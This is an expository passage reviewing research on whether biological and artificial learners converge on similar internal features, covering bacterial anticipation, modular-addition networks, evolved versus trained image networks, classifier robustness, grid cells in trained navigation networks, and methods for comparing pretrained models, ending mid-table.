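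The link also seems to harm the bacteria. In competition, the mutants were 12% to 20% less fit than their parent strain, even when maltose arrived an hour after galactose. Rai and colleagues conclude that *E. coli* never evolved this link because making the maltose proteins early does more harm than good. This is plausible, but the competing mutants may have carried other harmful mutations, since the researchers sequenced only selected genes. A fairer test would add only the relevant mutation to an otherwise normal cell.

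Yeast faces a similar trade-off. Wang, Atolia and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, grew 43 strains from different parts of the world on a mixture of glucose, which yeast prefers, and galactose. When the glucose ran out, some strains switched to galactose without a pause, while others took up to 9 hours to recover. The strains with the shortest pauses had switched on their galactose genes up to 4 hours before the glucose ran out, but they grew more slowly while they still had glucose. Among 15 strains, the timing of this preparation accounted for 83% of the variation in the length of the pause.

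Even members of the same species can therefore differ in whether they act on a regularity. The best strategy depends on how often the environment changes and how many resources preparation uses. Mahilkar and colleagues chose a poison as the second condition because they predicted from their model that anticipation evolves most easily when it brings a large benefit.

### Whether a cell represents anything

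One could object that "tracking" and "predicting" are only descriptions that observers impose on chemistry. CheA responds to receptors and motors respond to CheY, and a complete account of these reactions wouldn't need to mention information or beliefs.

Part of this objection is right. Mattingly and colleagues warn that CheA activity isn't necessarily the cell's estimate of the signal. Their information rates measure how well an ideal observer could infer the signal from the history of CheA activity. The cell contains no such observer, although its motors use much of this information. Endres likewise stresses that *E. coli* never explicitly estimates the direction of the gradient. The comparison with an optimal filter lets one read a receptor activity of 28% as a 28% belief that the cell is swimming down the gradient, but the fitted memory is about ten times too long for that belief to be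 accurate.

A feature, as defined here, requires only an internal state that tracks some quantity separately from other information, and experiments can test for this. Researchers can change the concentration of a chemical and measure how CheA responds. They can also change the background concentration and find that equal proportional changes still have nearly equal effects. If they delete the gene for CheY, the cell can't tumble and so can't use the signal. These results don't depend on how anyone describes the cell.

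Deciding what to call the feature is harder, because the disjunction problem arises again. Many of these experiments used methyl-aspartate, a chemical that *E. coli* swims towards but can't digest. The cell's internal state is wrong in this case if it represents food, but right if it represents whatever binds to the receptor.

One approach is to count only the information that helps an organism survive, which some researchers call *semantic information*. *Inferring the Chemotaxis Distortion Function from Cellular Decision Strategies* (2025) analyses bacterial chemotaxis along these lines. A related approach uses the population's history, as the evolution experiments show. In the alternating populations, rhamnose switches on a defence against the poison paraquat before any paraquat is present. It is reasonable to call this a prediction, because the response evolved only where paraquat followed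 rhamnose. But this justification depends on the population's past. A chemically identical cell built from scratch would respond to rhamnose in the same way, and no measurement of its present state could show what the response was for.

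## Training experiments that change one factor at a time

The evolution experiments with bacteria changed the environment but not the learner. Researchers can change either one much more easily with artificial networks. They can train fifty networks from different random weights on the same data and see which features recur. They can then repeat the experiment, changing only one factor: the architecture, the data or the training method.

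Training networks from scratch lets researchers change one factor at a time, which they can't do when comparing finished models. Two image models from different companies usually differ in size, architecture, objective and data, though some of their data may come from the same websites. If they have similar features, anything they share could be the reason. However, researchers can usually repeat training from scratch many times only with small networks and simple tasks.

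### Adding numbers on a clock

*Modular addition* is addition with numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In these experiments, a network learns the sums for a clock with, for example, 59 or 113 hours. It receives each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3.

Many of these networks end up placing the numbers on a circle and representing each one by the cosine and sine of its angle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Two standard identities then give the sum:

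cos(300° + 90°) = cos 300° cos 90° − sin 300° sin 90° = 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = sin 300° cos 90° + cos 300° sin 90° = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1. The network scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point and picks the answer with the highest score. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. A second circle, on which each hour is 150° instead of 30°, makes this less likely. Adding the scores from both circles gives the correct answer 2 and every other answer at most 1. Each circle corresponds to waves of a different *frequency*, and networks typically learn several frequencies.

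In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested how consistently networks learn such features. They included more general tasks, such as finding the combined effect of two reorderings of five cards. In these tasks, a square table of numbers, or *matrix*, replaces the angle, and multiplying matrices replaces adding angles. Mathematicians can list the basic kinds of matrix available for each task. For modular addition, this is essentially a list of frequencies.

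Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven tasks, with four random starts each. They found features from the relevant list in every case. In one network trained on five cards, deleting the most important kind of feature raised the error far above that of random guessing.

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the five-card task with the same data and architecture. Most learned two kinds of feature and some learned more, but which kinds they learned varied between networks. They call this *weak universality*, meaning that networks learn features from the same family, but which ones they learn is somewhat arbitrary. Only the random starting weights differed, so neither the task nor the architecture can explain why one network learned different features from another.

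### The clock and the pizza

Networks that place numbers on the same circles can still combine them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the Clock and describes networks that use an alternative, the Pizza.

The Pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Extra circles compensate for this. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 33% of sums, and three together for 91%.

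The Clock has to multiply quantities from the two inputs. *Attention*, a mechanism that lets a network adjust how much it draws on each input, makes this easier. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers can compute easily. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a setting that controls the mix of fixed and learned attention, and trained networks at many values of it. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the Pizza, and those with mostly learned attention the Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention before the Clock became the more common result. Because the task was the same throughout, the difference in method came from a learning constraint.

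These results cover only networks that arranged the numbers in an almost perfect circle, and learning modular addition clearly doesn't always produce one. Only 34% of the networks with one attention layer did this, and only about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a complicated three-dimensional curve. These networks may still use waves, because the standard for a circle was strict and some of the curves resemble plots of waves of different frequencies against each other.

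### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza carry out the same abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

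In a network, each wave only partly narrows down the answer, because a neuron is most active for answers near the peaks of its wave, which are evenly spaced around the clock. Waves of several frequencies together leave only one good candidate.

Neurons with different frequencies look very different, but when McCracken and colleagues renumbered the hours to suit each neuron's frequency, typical neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all followed the same single wave. In the simpler networks, the researchers could usually replace the neurons with ideal waves without losing accuracy. Deeper networks with attention needed more complicated combinations of waves in their later layers.

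They also proved how many frequencies are enough if a network picks them at random. On a clock with n hours, suppose the correct answer must beat every other by at least a fraction δ of the highest possible score, with probability at least ρ. Then it is enough for the number of frequencies, m, to satisfy

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For a margin of one tenth and a probability of 90%, five frequencies are enough for a 59-hour clock and nine for a 5,900-hour clock. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n, the number of hours on the clock. The exception was networks with a single hidden layer and fixed codes for the inputs, which learned about n/2 frequencies, or 29 for a 59-hour clock. Adding another layer, or letting the network learn its own input codes, reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

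This description is informative because it makes predictions that could have failed, whereas a vague enough description would make any two methods look alike. Whether the networks converge still depends on how closely they are compared. They share a family of features and perhaps an overall plan, but differ in which frequencies they use, how many they use and how they combine them.

For reordering cards, researchers dispute even the plan the networks use. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained under the same conditions as Chughtai's and concluded that they use a different method, sorting the reorderings into sets instead of multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues think their own plan covers both kinds of task, but they haven't tested the many tasks in between. Two careful teams can attribute different algorithms to the same kind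 of network, which makes it harder to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm.

### Why symmetry leads to waves

Waves keep appearing partly because the task is symmetric. In modular addition, adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the answer unchanged. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, a network whose output stays the same under a set of symmetries must have weights that form the waves belonging to those symmetries. These waves are ordinary sines and cosines for movement around a circle, and the matrices on Chughtai and colleagues' list for reordering cards.

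For example, suppose one neuron adds up a ring of four pixels with weights 1, 0, −1 and 0 (values of a cosine), and another uses weights 0, 1, 0 and −1 (values of a sine). If only the first pixel is bright, the two responses are 1 and 0. If only the second is bright, they are 0 and 1. The squares of the responses add up to 1 wherever the bright pixel is, so their sum detects the pixel regardless of its position. The same works for any pattern on the ring, because moving the pattern by one pixel rotates the pair of responses by a fixed angle, which doesn't change the sum of their squares. Only waves give pairs of weights with this property.

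This is an environmental constraint, since the symmetry belongs to the task and the theorem applies to any network that fully respects it. But the theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a network, and it can't predict which frequencies a small network will rely on.

The environment can also influence which frequencies a network uses. On a 66-hour clock, some frequencies fit the factors of 66 exactly, and McCracken and colleagues found that all their architectures favoured these. A 59-hour clock has no such frequencies, because 59 is prime.

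### Two ways to draw a skull

Networks trained on modular addition often learn an orderly solution. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, describe a task where training produced a perfect result with disorderly features.

Each of their networks produces a single image by taking each pixel's coordinates and outputting that pixel's colour. Each neuron's activity across the pixels also forms an image, so people can see everything that happens inside the network.

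Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The site then randomly altered the networks that generated the chosen images, sometimes adding neurons, to make the next generation. Nobody set a target, but over many generations visitors found pictures of skulls, butterflies and other recognisable things.

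Kumar and colleagues rearranged an evolved network that draws a skull into standard layers without changing its computation. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two skulls look identical, but in the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing one in the trained network just distorts the picture.

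Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation a *unified factored representation*, because it encodes each regularity once and keeps separate things separate. They call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. They found a similar contrast for two more pictures. They also looked at combinations of neurons, in case examining neurons one at a time had hidden any order in the trained network, but still found disorder.

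This is strong evidence that an agent can match its environment perfectly without learning the features that people would use to describe it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. They point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. But as the skulls illustrate, correct answers can't show whether a model uses one method of counting or several.

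The comparison is limited because each network learned only one picture. Huh and colleagues expect convergence to come from the pressure of learning many tasks, which these networks didn't face. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might benefit from representing symmetry once and reusing it. Kumar and colleagues suggest this experiment but didn't run it.

The two procedures also differed in several ways at once. Picbreeder had human judges and no fixed target, and its networks started small. Symmetry and a face-like pattern appeared in the skull's ancestors before the skull did, so later generations could build on them. An older experiment suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. Woolley and Stanley (2011) made Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm aim for existing Picbreeder images, and according to Kumar and colleagues,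 the resulting networks were much larger than the originals, though size is only an indirect sign of disorder.

The visitors themselves may be one source of the readable features, because people like symmetry and the visitors chose the parents in every generation. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the visitors with AI models that process both images and text. In one of the resulting networks, which drew a skull, changing a weight mostly left the skull recognisable, unlike in Kumar and colleagues' trained network. But no weight neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. The absence of such weights fits the idea that human taste contributed to the readable features. However, the evidence comes from only one skull network, and the AI models had learned from human data.

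### Making gradient descent more orderly

Later experiments changed fewer factors. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, randomised its other weights and retrained them by gradient descent. Many of the features became symmetric, though they were less orderly than those in the evolved network.

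Do and colleagues also started with a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others, which cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343. Its features again became more orderly. Removing the same number of weights in three other ways didn't have this effect, so the pattern of connections matters as well as their number. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number depended on the picture.

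The measure of order is crude. An AI model judged whether the picture was still recognisable after a change to each weight, and the score was the share of weights that passed. A weight that barely affects the picture would pass even if it had nothing to do with an orderly feature.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective. They trained one network to draw a picture and a second to compress the first network's internal activity. The first network also had to keep that activity easy to compress. With this added objective, gradient descent produced much more regular features for the butterfly.

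The same pressure helped networks learn division on a 97-hour clock. One ordinary network fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve problems it hadn't seen, a delay researchers call *grokking*. With the extra pressure, the median network needed about a twelfth as many steps as the median without it. A suitable objective can therefore encourage more orderly features without human judges or evolution.

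Whether a network has orderly features also matters, even when its output is already perfect. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate this with the V-shaped function y = |x|. One network might use a single slope for both arms of the V, while another encodes each arm separately. They repeatedly retrained networks on the right arm alone, first towards a different slope and then back to the original. Hand-built networks with a shared slope preserved the left arm much better than networks trained in the usual way. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage with images. But if the new slope was too different, retraining damaged the orderly networks as well.

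But order doesn't guarantee convergence. Between −1 and 1, the V could be one piece of an endless zigzag. A network might represent the V by a slope or by the frequency of the zigzag, and both would be orderly. Lehman and Stanley make this point, which limits what their programme can show about shared features. They co-wrote Kumar and colleagues' paper and the work on compression, so the results from a separate group, Do and colleagues, are a useful check.

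### Photographs at several resolutions

Image classifiers give a different kind of evidence because we can compare their mistakes, such as labelling the apple as a toaster, with human judgement. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to bring a classifier closer to human judgement by changing how it receives photographs.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave the network four copies of each photograph at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels. They added noise to each copy and slightly shifted its position, contrast and colour. They took the idea from human vision, because people's eyes move constantly and see the same object with different amounts of blur. They also combined predictions from the network's intermediate layers to choose the answer. They had found that when an attack makes the final layer classify a picture of a dog as a car, most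 earlier layers still respond to it as a dog.

The resulting mistakes were often easy to understand. The attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky. Starting from a plain grey image and increasing the score for "apple" produced something that looked like an apple, but the same procedure on an ordinary classifier produced noise.

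In these examples, each colour value could change by up to half its full range, sixteen times the limit in the standard robustness test. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also judged the images mainly by eye, without a systematic test on human volunteers.

They reported that their classifiers were unusually robust as well. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that this was mostly a result of weak testing. They trained the classifier with the official code and measured its accuracy when each colour value could change by at most 3% of its range:

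| Test | 10 categories | 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 64% |
| Original attack | 62% | 48% |
| Stronger attack | 11% | 14% |

The classifier's random noise and voting rule had made it hard to calculate, in the original attack, which way to change the pixels. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many random draws and designed their attacks against a version with a simpler voting rule. Most of the altered images then fooled the full classifier too. Fort discovered a bug in their first report that allowed changes that were too large, but these figures come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test Fort and Lakshminarayanan's largest combinations of models because they weren't public.

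Some of the successful small changes made sense to people, such as one that made a cat more like a dog, but others didn't. Errors that make sense to people are therefore not a reliable sign that a classifier draws its category boundaries where people do.

How researchers search for a classifier's errors also affects whether people can recognise anything in them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan produced recognisable images from ordinary classifiers, which had never trained on several resolutions at once, by searching for changes at many resolutions together and adding noise and small shifts. Ordinary classifiers must therefore contain much information about what the categories look like to people, which the usual attack fails to reveal. Any attack on a classifier with stacked inputs has to work through all four resolutions, so it searches in a similar way. Part of the difference between the two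 kinds of classifier may therefore be a measurement artefact.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* bases its claim that training at several resolutions makes a classifier's concepts more human-like on this experiment. The experiment is much weaker evidence of shared concepts than it first appeared, because the new classifier still fails on most images under a strong attack. All the classifiers also learned from human labels, so even perfect agreement with people could have come from the labels.

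### Which factor each experiment isolates

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Random start (Chughtai and colleagues) | Task, data and architecture | Same family, different selection |
| Amount of learned attention (Zhong and colleagues) | Task | Similar circles, different ways of combining them |
| Number of hours on the clock (McCracken and colleagues) | Types of architecture | Preference for frequencies that fit the factors |
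| Open-ended evolution or gradient descent (Kumar and colleagues) | Picture and layers | Orderly or tangled |
| Pressure to be compressible (Sheppard and colleagues) | Picture and use of gradient descent | More orderly |
| Resolutions, noise and voting (Fort and Lakshminarayanan) | Photographs and labels | More readable errors, but little robustness |

The experiments that vary the random start, the attention setting and the pressure to be compressible are the cleanest comparisons. The evolved networks and the multi-resolution classifiers each combine several changes, so they show that the learner matters but not which part of it.

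Among these experiments, only those that change the number of hours on the clock vary the environment. The others, like the proof about deep linear networks, keep the task fixed and vary the learner, so they are bound to reveal more about learning constraints than about the environment. A fairer test of the environment's influence would give the same learners tasks with different symmetries, or with none, and check whether the waves change or disappear as the theorem predicts.

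## Grid cells in brains and in trained networks

Researchers compared the modular-addition networks only with each other. In navigation they can also compare networks with real neurons, because some cells in mammals' brains respond to position in an unusually regular way. In 2018 two groups trained networks to navigate and reported similar responses inside them. Other researchers soon objected that the resemblance came from choices the networks' designers had made.

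### Grid cells and path integration

A *grid cell* is a neuron in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, that fires when the animal is at a corner of an imaginary triangular lattice covering the floor. Each corner has six equally distant neighbours, so researchers also call the pattern hexagonal. Hafting and colleagues described these cells in rats in 2005, and others later found them in mice and bats. The hippocampus contains *place cells*, which fire in one or several places with no regular spacing.

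*Path integration* means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Someone who walks three steps north and four steps east in the dark can work out that the starting point is five steps away.

Grid cells suit this task because they come in groups, called modules. All the cells in a module have the same lattice, but each cell's lattice is shifted by a different amount. In a simplified example, an animal walks along a corridor and has two modules, whose patterns repeat every 30 cm and every 50 cm. At 70 cm from the door, the first module registers 10 (the remainder after dividing by 30) and the second registers 20. If the animal walks another 40 cm, each module adds 40 and again keeps only the remainder, which gives 20 and 10. These are the correct remainders for 110 cm. Each module updates independently of the other, and together they can distinguish every position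 up to 150 cm.

Experimental evidence also links grid cells to path integration. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes an experiment on mice in which removing one type of receptor disrupted grid cells but spared other cells that respond to position. The mice became worse at path integration.

### The first networks with grids

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 100 units on an animal's simulated walks. The network was *recurrent*, meaning its activity at each step feeds into the next. It received the animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Cueva and Wei then mapped where in the arena each unit was active and sorted the maps into types by eye. Some units had several regularly spaced patches of activity.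 Others responded along walls or in parallel bands, as some neurons in the entorhinal cortex do.

The networks' lattices didn't match the brain's very well. They were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas, whereas real grid cells usually keep a triangular lattice even in a square arena. The networks formed lattices only when Cueva and Wei added noise and penalised high activity.

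Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a larger network to output the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells instead of coordinates. At each training step, they randomly switched off half the units in one layer, a technique called *dropout*.

Banino and colleagues gave each unit a *grid score*, which is high if the unit's map matches itself when turned by 60° but not when turned by 30°. They compared these scores with those of maps whose patches of activity they had shuffled. By this standard, 129 of the layer's 512 units were grid-like. Over 100 repeats of the training, an average of 23% of units were grid-like. No grids appeared without dropout. An agent built on this network learned to take shortcuts through mazes, and silencing its most grid-like units harmed its navigation more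 than silencing other units.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that the units in Banino and colleagues' network scored no higher than smoothed random noise. Smoothing turns noise into blobs of similar size, and a few blobs in a square room can easily form a rough hexagon by chance. At least some of the units' original resemblance to grid cells may therefore have been a measurement artefact.

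### Eleven thousand networks

If path integration forces a network to develop grid cells, most networks that learn the task should have them. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 recurrent networks with different architectures, training methods, random starts and targets. They counted a network as successful if its position estimate was off by less than 10 cm in an arena 2.2 metres wide, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

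The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had even one grid-like unit. The 10% figure depends on which settings the researchers tried, so it isn't the probability that a typical network trained to navigate develops grids. If anything, it is too high, because they concentrated on settings that had produced grids in earlier work.

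The comparison between targets is more informative:

| What the network had to output | Learned to navigate | Developed lattices |
|---|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | Mostly | No |
| Distance and angle from a fixed point | Mostly | No |
| Place cells with a simple bump of activity | Mostly | No |
| Place cells with a bump surrounded by a ring of suppression | Mostly | Sometimes |
| The same, but with several bumps of varied width per cell | Yes | No |

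The ring of suppression didn't improve navigation, and real place cells don't have one. Real place cells have several bumps of varied width, and adding these removed the grids. Even the networks with grids usually had only one module, whose spacing depended on the bump width the researchers chose. Animals have several modules, each with a spacing roughly 1.4 times that of the next smaller one.

### How a target selects a lattice

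A theory that Sorscher and colleagues first published in 2019 explains why the ring matters. Any map of activity across a floor can be built from waves of different lengths, such as broad and narrow stripes. A target with a ring of suppression contains much more of some wavelengths than of others.

One can make such a target by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one. Blurring a striped pattern with a bump of width σ leaves a fraction exp(−2π²σ²/L²) of its contrast, where L is the distance from one stripe to the next. Suppose the widths are 12 cm and 24 cm, and both bumps have the same total volume:

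| Pattern | Left by the narrow bump | Left by the wide bump | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Stripes every 220 cm | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Stripes every 80 cm | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Stripes every 30 cm | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Both bumps preserve very broad patterns, which cancel in the subtraction, and both erase very fine ones. Only wavelengths around 80 cm remain strong. With the narrow bump alone, the uniform pattern is the strongest, so no wavelength stands out.

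The theory treats each unit's map, g, as an attempt to reproduce the table of target activities, P, as accurately as possible:

minimise ‖P − ggᵀP‖² + (penalty for negative activity), with g at a fixed overall strength

The first term measures how much of the target the map does not reproduce. It is smallest when g consists of the waves that are strongest in the target, so here the map would repeat about every 80 cm. Waves in every direction work equally well, so the first term allows stripes, squares, hexagons and irregular mixtures.

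The penalty for negative activity separates otherwise equally good patterns. Two equal waves at right angles form a square lattice that rises to 2 and falls to −2. Three waves at 60° to each other can form a hexagonal lattice that rises to 3 and falls only to −1.5. Keeping a unit's activity from going negative, as with a neuron's firing rate, should therefore favor hexagonal lattices. In a small room, few waves fit between the walls except those parallel to them, which could explain Cueva and Wei's rectangular lattices.

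This argument resembles the one for waves in modular addition, except that those waves came from the symmetry of the task. In this case the wavelength depends on the shape of the target, and the derivation doesn't involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues even got hexagonal grids from a network that never had to path-integrate, by giving it the same kind of target and forbidding negative weights.

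Small details of the target can therefore determine whether a network develops grids. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that earlier papers described two bumps of equal height, but the code used bumps scaled to equal volume. On a two-dimensional floor, a bump of the same height and twice the width has four times the volume, so the uniform pattern no longer cancels and is stronger than any stripes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the version described in the papers, they got no grids.

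### The reply and the counter-reply

Sorscher and colleagues answered in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that hexagonal grids robustly emerge "precisely when prior theory predicts they should". On this view, if most networks in a survey lack grids, it is mainly because most of the settings were wrong for producing them.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that they objected to choosing a target because it produced grids and then presenting the grids as a consequence of path integration, not to the need to tune settings. They also argued that the theory isn't reliable even on its own terms. As it predicts, networks with targets outside a certain range didn't develop lattices, but most networks with targets inside that range didn't either. In one search of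 1,086 runs within the range, only one run scored better than the standard target, and two runs that differed from that one only in their random start scored poorly.

The two groups also disagree about how sensitive the grids are to the width of the target. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that changing the width from 12 cm to 11 cm or 13 cm removed the grids, while Sorscher and colleagues reported grids throughout that range. Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated their test with networks as large as Sorscher's and again found that the grids were fragile.

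Sorscher and colleagues had also released code for a network, with an architecture like Banino and colleagues', that produced square lattices from targets without a ring. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, the lattices disappeared, but the network still navigated well.

The theory needs a ring of suppression that nobody has observed in place cells. This is a more serious problem than the dispute over the exact widths, because a brain could have finely tuned settings, as Dorrell and Whittington point out. Both sides' results indicate that learning to path-integrate isn't enough to produce a hexagonal lattice.

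### What path integration does explain

Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration explains a different part of the grid-cell pattern, the lattices' shared orientation. When researchers use a target with a ring but don't require path integration, the units form hexagonal lattices, but these fall into two groups whose orientations differ by about 30°. When the network must also path-integrate, its lattices line up, as all the lattices in a module do in the brain.

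Aligned lattices are a poor way to record position. If one cell fires identically at two places because both are corners of its lattice, every other cell in the module also responds identically at both. Rotating some of the lattices would fix this. But with aligned lattices, a step north moves activity from a given cell to the same neighbour wherever the animal is, so the module needs only one rule for each movement.

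Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best code under different requirements, for a small number of neurons that can't have negative activity:

| | Simple (linear) readout | Flexible (nonlinear) readout |
|---|---|---|
| Only record position | Place cells with one field | Cells with several scattered fields |
| Also path-integrate | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

Several modules become useful with a flexible readout because it can respond to particular combinations of active cells. With more neurons than positions, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. The advantage of several modules therefore depends on the task and on two learning constraints, scarce neurons and the type of readout. This is a better explanation than path integration alone, and it doesn't use a target with a ring. But the calculation assumes a particular measure of how well a code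 separates places.

Schaeffer's group has taken a similar approach with a later network that isn't trained to copy place cells. MIT's *New AI models emulate natural intelligence* notes that earlier models needed constant information about absolute position, which animals don't have. The new network learns to path-integrate while keeping the codes for different places well separated, and it develops several modules. However, its objective also rewards preserving small distances. Dorrell and Whittington show that a similar objective favours one band of wavelengths, much as the ring does, so an objective can still filter wavelengths without a designed target.

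*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) reports hexagonal patterns in a network that path-integrates and predicts its own future sensory state, and calls them a convergent solution. One successful design can't establish convergence, because other networks might predict equally well without the patterns. Finding out how many do would take a survey like Schaeffer and colleagues'.

### The same pattern with a different job

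A network with convincing grids may not use them as the brain does. In the leading model of the brain's circuit, some grid cells respond only when the animal is also heading in a particular direction. These cells pass activity to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction. Recordings of connections between the two kinds of cell fit this model, according to Dorrell and Whittington.

Standard recurrent networks seem to work differently. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies in which such networks could still path-integrate without their grid units. The networks relied on units that respond in parallel bands, with each group tracking movement along one direction. They then built grids from these bands because the training objective rewarded grids. Similar activity maps can therefore come from different mechanisms, and only removing the units shows whether the network needs them.

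Sorscher and colleagues do have evidence of a deeper similarity. In their trained networks, the stable patterns of activity form a doughnut-shaped surface, as they do in recordings of real grid cells. When they arranged the units by the positions of their lattices, nearby units on average excited each other and more distant ones inhibited each other, much as in hand-built models of the brain's circuit. But these networks had also learned from a target with a ring, so the results can't show that the task alone leads to such a circuit.

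### When a match is evidence about the task

When a brain and a network share a feature, it doesn't follow that their shared task requires it. Schaeffer and colleagues give two reasons. Different objectives can lead to the same solution, so the network's objective may not be the brain's. Some networks, for example, developed hexagonal grids without path integration. One objective can also have many solutions, so another network might do equally well without the feature, and thousands of networks did path-integrate without developing hexagonal grids.

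Nearly all the successful networks did represent position, as rats do. The task requires this, since any agent that reports where it is must track its position somehow, but it doesn't require a lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues expect the same of other tasks. For example, any system that finds ripe apples in photographs must track something like round red objects, but its individual units needn't resemble particular neurons.

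The designers' knowledge of the brain is also a kind of common source, because they knew what grid cells looked like and could keep adjusting targets and penalties until a network produced them. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris told the McGovern Institute that reproducing a known result, or "postdiction", is weaker evidence than a prediction, because networks have so many adjustable settings that a match isn't very surprising.

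Theorists did make one real prediction before anyone had found grid cells. Samsonovich and McNaughton proposed that a brain with a limited number of neurons could track position across a large space by reusing the same cells at regular intervals. They were right about the repetition but expected a square lattice.

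## Large comparisons of pretrained models

Researchers compare large models trained on photographs or text by looking at how each model arranges the same inputs. Unlike researchers who study grid cells, they don't know in advance which patterns to look for in each unit. They also can't pair up the neurons of two models. For example, one model's layer may have 768 neurons and another's 4,096.

### Comparing networks through distances

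Suppose two image models process the same 1,000 photographs. Each model turns every photograph into a vector, so one can calculate the distance between any two photographs inside each model. If photographs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other, the models have similar representations, even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

The method can also compare a vision model with a language model if each photograph has a caption. The vision model processes the photographs, the language model processes the captions, and researchers treat each photograph and its caption as one item.

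*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares everything at once. It uses each model's kernel, the table of dot products, after subtracting the model's average vector from all its vectors. If K and L are the two tables, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of items. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. If each model had only one neuron, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two neurons' activities.

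*Mutual nearest neighbours* uses much less of the table. For each item, one lists the k closest items in each model and counts how many are on both lists. The score is the average count divided by k. Here is an invented example with k = 2, in which the image model goes mostly by looks and the language model mostly by how people write about the animals:

| Animal | Closest in the image model | Closest in the language model | On both lists |
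|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, tiger | 1 |
| Cat | tiger, dog | dog, goldfish | 1 |
| Tiger | cat, wolf | wolf, cat | 2 |
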